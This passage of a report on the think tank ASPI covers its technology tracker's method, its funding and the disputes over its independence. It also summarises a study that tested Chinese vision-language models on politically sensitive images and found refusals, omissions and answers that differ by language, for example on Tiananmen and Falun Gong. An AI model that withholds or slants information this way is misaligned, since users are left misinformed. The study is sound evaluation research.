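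The ten technologies added in December 2025 included generative AI, brain–computer interfaces and geoengineering. The United States then led in eight of the 74 technologies, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* noted that generative AI and computer vision both carried a high risk of Chinese monopoly.

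*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published in The Strategist, describes the 2026 update, which covered the same 74 technologies. China took the lead in three that the United States had led narrowly: natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The number of technologies with a high monopoly rating rose from 33 to 41. Advanced data analytics and machine learning joined that group, doubling the AI category's high ratings to four. India had moved ahead of the United States into second place in 16 of the technologies that China led.

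In 2026 ASPI also extended the tracker to patents, which should cover some of the commercial work that companies never describe in journals. IP Australia, the government's patent office, helped with patent searches and analysis, though ASPI notes that this help does not mean the office endorses the findings.

### What highly cited papers miss

The tracker scores countries on published research, so it misses methods that companies keep secret and work done in classified weapons laboratories. It also leaves out manufacturing. A country that publishes the leading papers on a semiconductor material may still be unable to make the chips at a competitive price.

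Citations have their own problems as a measure of quality. If scientists tend to cite colleagues from their own country, a country with many scientists will get more papers into the top 10% without doing better work. The top 10% is also a broad category, and a breakthrough counts the same as a solid paper that only just qualifies.

As a check, ASPI also uses the H-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a country's papers have at least *h* citations each. If the two measures put different countries first, ASPI regards the race as too close to call. More often, both put the same country well ahead. But both are based on citation counts, so they would agree even if citation habits had skewed the whole ranking.

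Evidence from outside the citation system would be more useful, but patents give a mixed picture. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports that innovators in China filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025, nearly four times as many as those in the United States. But Kong (2026), in *China rare earth industry has critical weakness, study finds*, reports research that placed China behind Japan and the United States in key patents for advanced rare earth technologies, despite its vast mining industry. Neither result tests the tracker directly, since one covers every field and the other a single industry, but they show that China's position can look quite different when researchers count important patents rather than all patents.

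Anyone repeating ASPI's count would need access to Web of Science, the search queries and the dictionary of more than 2,000 institutions that the team uses to reconcile different spellings and names. According to ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), non-subscribers can view the results for only three technologies: smart materials, supercapacitors and a type of communications network.

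ASPI's 2024 report calls high-impact research a "leading indicator" of a country's research performance, strategic intent and potential future capability. ASPI doesn't claim to measure who is ahead today. This answers much of the criticism about production, because factories may be built later. But it also makes the ranking a forecast, which can only be judged with a record of how often research leads became industrial or military leads, and after how many years.

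ASPI's examples include Iran, which ranked fourth in research on drones and swarming robots in 2011–2015 and has ranked third for a decade in research on a form of propulsion that lets submarines stay submerged for weeks. The drone example fits the argument well, but ASPI picked it with hindsight. In the 2026 update Iran also ranks above the United States in smart materials and biofuels, but it would be rash to forecast from this that Iranian industry will overtake America's in either field.

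The word "monopoly" can also mislead. Publishing most of the papers in a field doesn't give a country a monopoly on the knowledge in them, because scientists elsewhere can read them. The people and laboratories behind the work are harder to copy. ASPI's companion Talent Tracker comes closer to measuring this by following where researchers who wrote highly cited papers studied and where they now work, although it can only include those with a sufficiently detailed public career record. The Strategist concluded from the 2026 update that in many technologies the question is no longer how to compete but how to avoid dependency. Publication counts are good evidence of a large and growing Chinese research effort, but they don't support a conclusion that strong.

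### Testing Chinese AI models

In part of their December 2025 study, Ryan and colleagues tested how AI models describe politically sensitive images. They chose images because earlier researchers had mostly studied censorship of text. Chinese developers have legal reasons to make their models cautious. A national standard requires them to test a model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable".

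The researchers tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek VL2, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5V. They compared these with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 160 sensitive images covered 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Hong Kong protests, Falun Gong and Chinese Communist Party leaders. There were also three control groups of 10 to 20 images each. The researchers prompted each model to describe the image briefly and explain its likely context and meaning. They gave the prompt in English, in the Simplified Chinese used in mainland China and in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and ran each test three times.

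The study's best design choice was to test Qwen and GLM through two kinds of host, one based in the United States and one in Singapore. A company that hosts a model can add its own filters, so comparing hosts helps to separate the effects of those filters from what the model learned in training.

Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images when accessed through Alibaba's own cloud service. Through an American host, it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Nearly all the remaining refusals were text generated by the model, not error messages, which suggests that they came from its training. GLM answered almost everything through its American host but nothing about party leaders or Uyghur protests through Zhipu's service. Alibaba's filter was also crude, blocking 15% of the prompts in a control group that mainly showed protests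 unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

The team then looked at what the models left out when they did answer. On Tiananmen, all four Chinese models tended to avoid words such as "crackdown", and Ernie, GLM and Qwen tended to present the event as necessary for stability. When shown a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the group's persecution if the prompt was in English, but if it was in Simplified Chinese, Ernie gave the Chinese government's position and warned the user against cults.

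To compare whole answers, the researchers used software that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the results. They subtracted the usual distance for the control images so that ordinary variation would not look like censorship. Qwen's answers changed most between languages. The measure can miss important differences. Two of Qwen's answers about infant deaths in the Great Leap Forward were only 0.08 apart on a scale where 0 means nearly identical and 1 means no overlap, but the English one attributed the deaths much more directly to government policy.

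Omissions are harder to interpret than refusals. Only GLM and Gemini named Hu Jintao, China's former president, from his picture. GPT-5 described a man in formal clothes, which Ryan and colleagues attributed to OpenAI's privacy rules. DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave similarly vague answers, which a privacy rule could also explain. DeepSeek's model was also small and had limited reasoning ability, so the team could not tell whether it had withheld the meaning of an image or failed to recognise it. The instructions may also have affected the results. They included each model's name and developer, and the researchers observed that this often brought out behaviour that reflected Chinese regulations. Ordinary users who don't include these details might see less of that behaviour.

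The finding on Qwen fits with other work. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an investigation by the China Media Project in which Qwen3 produced internal rules to stay positive about China but neutral about the United States, Kenya or Belgium. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the Hong Kong protests.

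But Chinese models differ from one another, and companies replace them quickly. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Some of the Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a later model in the GLM family that ASPI tested, answered yes and said the violations were extensively documented.

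## Who paid for the work, and the dispute over its independence

Australia's Department of Defence gives ASPI a core grant of A$4 million a year. ASPI raises the rest of its income from other Australian agencies, foreign governments, companies and charities, mostly for particular projects and events. Its accounts have no separate budget for the cyber unit, but they list each funder and the purpose of each payment, so readers can trace some of the unit's money.

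### What the accounts show

In 2024–25 ASPI took in A$14.3 million. About two-thirds came from the Australian Government, consisting of the core grant, plus A$2.5 million to run an office in Washington for another year and nearly A$3 million from various departments and agencies. About a quarter of the money from departments and agencies paid for courses for the navy and air force.

Overseas governments gave A$1.44 million, a tenth of the total. The US State Department gave about A$792,000 of this for three projects: one on technology designed to influence what people think or do ("persuasive technology"), one on data, and one on defending against hackers who steal intellectual property. The European Commission gave A$416,000 for work on hybrid threats, which combine methods such as cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage but stop short of open war.

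Some smaller payments clearly relate to the unit's research. Australia's Office of National Intelligence paid A$164,800 for the Critical Technology Tracker. The Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit, gave A$151,103 for research on AI and human rights, the subject of the study by Ryan and colleagues. Cisco, a network equipment maker, paid A$100,000 for a project on "high-risk" technology suppliers in the Asia–Pacific. Cisco had a commercial interest in the subject, because governments mostly apply that label to Chinese companies such as Huawei, one of its competitors.

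The unit's share is easier to see in 2019–20, when it published the universities tracker and the Uyghur labour report, because ASPI (2021) still marked many payments in that year's accounts as being for the ICPC. Twelve companies, nearly all in technology, together paid A$945,000 for the centre alone. Microsoft gave the most (A$158,000), followed by Twitter (A$147,000), Amazon's cloud business (A$125,000) and Facebook (A$100,000). Payments from Australian agencies and others bring the total marked only for the ICPC to A$1.46 million.

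Three large foreign grants also paid for the centre's projects. The US State Department gave A$763,000 for work that included Mapping China's Technology Giants, and the US embassy in Canberra gave A$401,000 for work that included the universities tracker. The British foreign ministry gave A$437,000 for training Southeast Asian officials in cyber norms. These grants bring the total to about A$3.1 million, more than a quarter of ASPI's income that year. This rough estimate leaves out payments the centre shared with other programs and any part of the core grant it used, but it may include American money that paid for other teams' work.

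Foreign backers seem to have paid very little towards the centre's most famous report, *Uyghurs for sale*. The accounts list A$18,334 from the British embassy in China. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2020) also sponsored the centre directly, approving A$165,000 for its research in 2020–21 on foreign interference and disinformation in Southeast Asia and the South Pacific.

The table shows ASPI's main sources of income in millions of Australian dollars. The totals also include smaller sources, but the first total omits about A$0.15 million from events and other activities.

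| Source | 2019–20 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence core grant | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Defence grant for the Washington office | – | – | 2.50 |
| Other Australian federal funding | 3.64 | 3.50 | 2.98 |
| Overseas governments | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.44 |
| *of which the United States* | 1.37 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Private companies outside defence | 1.24 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Defence companies | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
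| Total | 11.41 | 12.18 | 14.31 |

Defence companies supplied only 3% or 4% of ASPI's income in each of these years, mostly as general sponsorship or support for conferences, although criticism of ASPI often focuses on arms makers. Technology companies mattered more to the cyber unit, and their support could change quickly. Microsoft paid ASPI about A$421,000 in 2023–24 but does not appear in the next year's list.

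### The American freeze of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. Wong (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Foreign-Aid Halt Is Making Scrutiny of China Even Harder* that ASPI had stopped work on China-related research and data projects worth about US$1.2 million, which dealt with cybersecurity and technology. Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump’s cuts bite* attributed the suspension to a pause in State Department grants, which was separate from the much larger cuts at the American aid agency, USAID.

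Danielle Cave, by then ASPI's director of strategy and research, told Wong that staff had moved to other projects where possible while ASPI looked for alternative support. She said other governments and supporters tended to give far smaller grants, or avoided funding work on China for fear of upsetting Beijing, though they eagerly read the results.

According to ASPI, American grants had supplied roughly 10% to 12% of its funding since 2019 and paid for about 70% of its China research. ASPI's accounts support the first figure, showing an American share of 12% in 2019–20 and about 10% in 2023–24. The second can't be confirmed from the accounts because they don't break down spending by the country studied. The two figures are compatible, though, because even if all the American money had gone to China research and covered 70% of it, that research would have taken up only about a sixth of ASPI's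 funding.

The freeze halted ASPI projects worth US$1.2 million, or about A$1.9 million, but ASPI still recorded A$792,000 from the State Department that financial year. This was about 44% less than the A$1.41 million the same three projects had brought in during 2023–24. Australia's financial year starts in July, so more than half of it had passed before the freeze. Except for contracts with specific deliverables, ASPI records income when the money arrives, so earlier payments would still count in full. The US$1.2 million could also include payments due in later years.

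The freeze was only part of ASPI's financial trouble. ASPI blamed its 2024–25 deficit of A$1.72 million on the freeze, a core grant that had not risen since 2018, and sponsors who held back while the government reviewed think-tank funding. But the deficit had been larger the year before, at about A$2.6 million, when ASPI was still receiving American money. Its net assets fell from A$5.4 million in mid-2023 to A$1.1 million two years later, not enough to cover another deficit as large as that of 2024–25.

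### Subscriptions and European money

Cave told Wong that ASPI would start charging for some of its most popular research. She said she would have preferred to keep it free, but ASPI did not have much choice. The State Department, the Australian Government and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, funded the first version of the technology tracker from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 ASPI moved all its data products to paid subscriptions, which it said would let it assign permanent analysts to the data.

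There is a good case for charging subscriptions, because a database needs updating long after the grant that built it has ended. A product with many subscribers also depends less on any one of them than a project does on its only sponsor. But charging means that fewer outsiders can check the data. The accounts for 2024–25 don't list subscriptions separately, so they don't show how much of the lost American money the fees could replace.

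European funding replaced part of the loss sooner. The European Commission provided A$416,000 in new funding in 2024–25, without which ASPI's income from overseas governments would have fallen to about A$1 million. The money was for work on hybrid threats, so it did not necessarily help the suspended projects on China.

The core grant is less secure than it used to be. It ends on 30 June 2027, so ASPI's council listed replacing it among the institute's main challenges in the *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025).

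### The charge of bias

Critics who say that ASPI takes a single line on China or serves its funders include Hugh White, its first executive director; Allan Behm, a former defence official; and the former Labor politicians Kim Carr and Bob Carr. In a 2020 documentary by the state newspaper China Daily, Geoff Raby, a former Australian ambassador to Beijing, accused ASPI of fuelling "the so-called China threat".

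In 2020 Beijing demanded an end to Australian government funding for ASPI in a list of 14 grievances with Australia, Greene wrote in The Nightly article *Security think tank ASPI in search of new head after director leaves*. Greene also wrote that Chinese spymasters had made ASPI a priority target for cyberattacks, which The Nightly revealed in 2024.

When an ASPI analyst publicly lamented the American freeze, the Chinese foreign ministry took it as an admission. *Australian anti-China think tank decried* (Zhao, 2025) quoted the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as saying that ASPI had no credibility and served the interests of its backers, including the US Department of Defense and arms manufacturers. She was partly right about the funding, since ASPI received A$201,000 from the US Department of Defense through a contractor in 2019–20. The charge that ASPI makes up its findings is much weaker,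 at least for the Xinjiang research, because key evidence for that research came from Chinese officials' own publicity.

Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, repeated to a Senate committee in October 2025 that the institute has no views of its own. Bassi (2025) states in *As instability grows, ASPI's work is more important than ever* that ASPI is one of the few think tanks that disclose all their funding sources in an annual report. It also registers some foreign money under Australia's foreign influence law. Major reports go through internal and external peer review, and the unit publishes descriptions of its methods.

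Without disclosure, critics would know much less about who pays ASPI, but disclosure only shows where to look for influence. The institute can also choose what its analysts study, even if their opinions are their own. A committee of ASPI staff, chaired by Bassi, assesses and approves the institute's research proposals.

When the freeze stopped American money, some of the China research stopped too, and Cave said there was no backup. A government that competes with China had largely determined how much of this research ASPI could do. This supports the critics' complaint about ASPI's priorities, but it isn't evidence that the State Department changed any findings.

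Twitter's funding raises a similar question. The company paid the centre in the same financial year that it gave researchers early access to data on Chinese accounts, and it had an interest in being seen to act against propaganda. But independent researchers could use the released posts to repeat much of the analysis.

ASPI's strained relations with the Australian Government, which supplies most of its money, also fit poorly with the idea that it serves its funders. At ASPI's conference in June 2026, Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, complained of errors in its work after a report on cuts to military funding. According to Greene, Labor politicians were also unhappy about ASPI's scrutiny of China while the government was repairing relations with Beijing. Some of them distrusted Bassi, who had worked for the Liberal foreign minister Marise Payne.

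### What Varghese found

In February 2024 the government commissioned Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, to review the roughly A$40 million a year it spends on outside strategic policy work. Varghese (2024) noted in *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* that ASPI attracted more comments, positive and negative, than any other institution he examined. The written submissions were very favourable, though he suspected ASPI had encouraged many of them, but people were more critical in his consultations.

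Varghese praised the Uyghur research and judged ASPI's work on cybersecurity influential and its work on foreign interference groundbreaking, though controversial. The cyber unit had built its reputation on these subjects.

Varghese mainly criticised ASPI's leadership, for what he called "op-ed overreach". He did not name the previous executive director, Peter Jennings, but found that many of Jennings's opinion pieces rested on personal views instead of deep ASPI research, and that too many were partisan or contained personal attacks. He thought this had damaged ASPI's reputation and that the council should have stepped in. Bassi and the council's chair were already changing course.

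This criticism doesn't show that the unit's research was biased, but Varghese didn't clear it of the charge either. He recorded complaints that some of ASPI's reports were overly ideological, without naming the reports or deciding whether the complaints were fair. His task was to examine funding and performance across the sector, so his praise for the research is an experienced reader's judgement, not an audit finding. Nobody had formally evaluated ASPI since 2007.

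Varghese opposed a blanket ban on foreign funding but advised extra caution and complete transparency. He wanted boards to consider how their combined outside funding affected the public's view of their independence. He also rejected as dangerous the idea of closing a think tank because a government disliked its analysis.

### The government's response and what followed

The Australian Government (2024) published its response on 19 December 2024. The table summarises the main proposals for ASPI and what became of them.

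| Varghese's proposal | Government's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the core grant to June 2027, then award five-year funding by open tender | Noted, with agreement in principle | Defence extended the grant, but later funding was still uncertain in September 2026 |
| Stop funding the Washington office | Agreed | The funding ended in June 2025 |
| Let the minister fill three of up to eight council seats, the opposition leader two and the council the rest | Agreed in principle | In August 2025 the minister still appointed the members |
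| Support tax-deductible status for gifts to ASPI | Noted | ASPI was still applying in October 2025 |

Jennings called Varghese's review the "Kill-ASPI" review, although it recommended extending the core grant. Bassi was milder, calling the government's decision "surprising, disappointing and a misjudgment" in *Labor accused of payback against think tank for its criticism of China*, a press report that opposition senator Paterson republished. The opposition accused the government of bias against ASPI.

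Much of the argument was about ASPI's work in Washington. Varghese thought that only the Australian Government, mainly through its embassy, should try to influence American policy on Australia's behalf. He pointed out that visiting ministers had never had trouble finding an American think tank to host them. Capital Brief's *Labor wants permanent say on ASPI board appointments* reported Bassi's reply that American think tanks are full of people who have just left government or will soon return to it. He thought Australia would need contacts with them during Trump's second term. ASPI planned to keep working in Washington without the grant.

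Bassi also saw a pattern of greater government control over independent think tanks, and the government's response partly supports his view. Varghese had wanted senior officials to approve the sector's annual research priorities, but the government gave that job to ministers. He had also wanted to give the council authority to appoint ASPI's executive director, and the government added that the council must consult the defence minister. But the new council would reduce the minister's direct influence.

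The appointment of Bassi's successor will test how much freedom the council has. By September 2026, Bassi had announced that he would not seek a second term when his first ends in 2027. The council, now led by the former Labor MP David Feeney, began looking for a replacement. Greene's sources said it wanted someone non-partisan with a strong academic record. Greene expected the defence minister, Richard Marles, to make the final decision.
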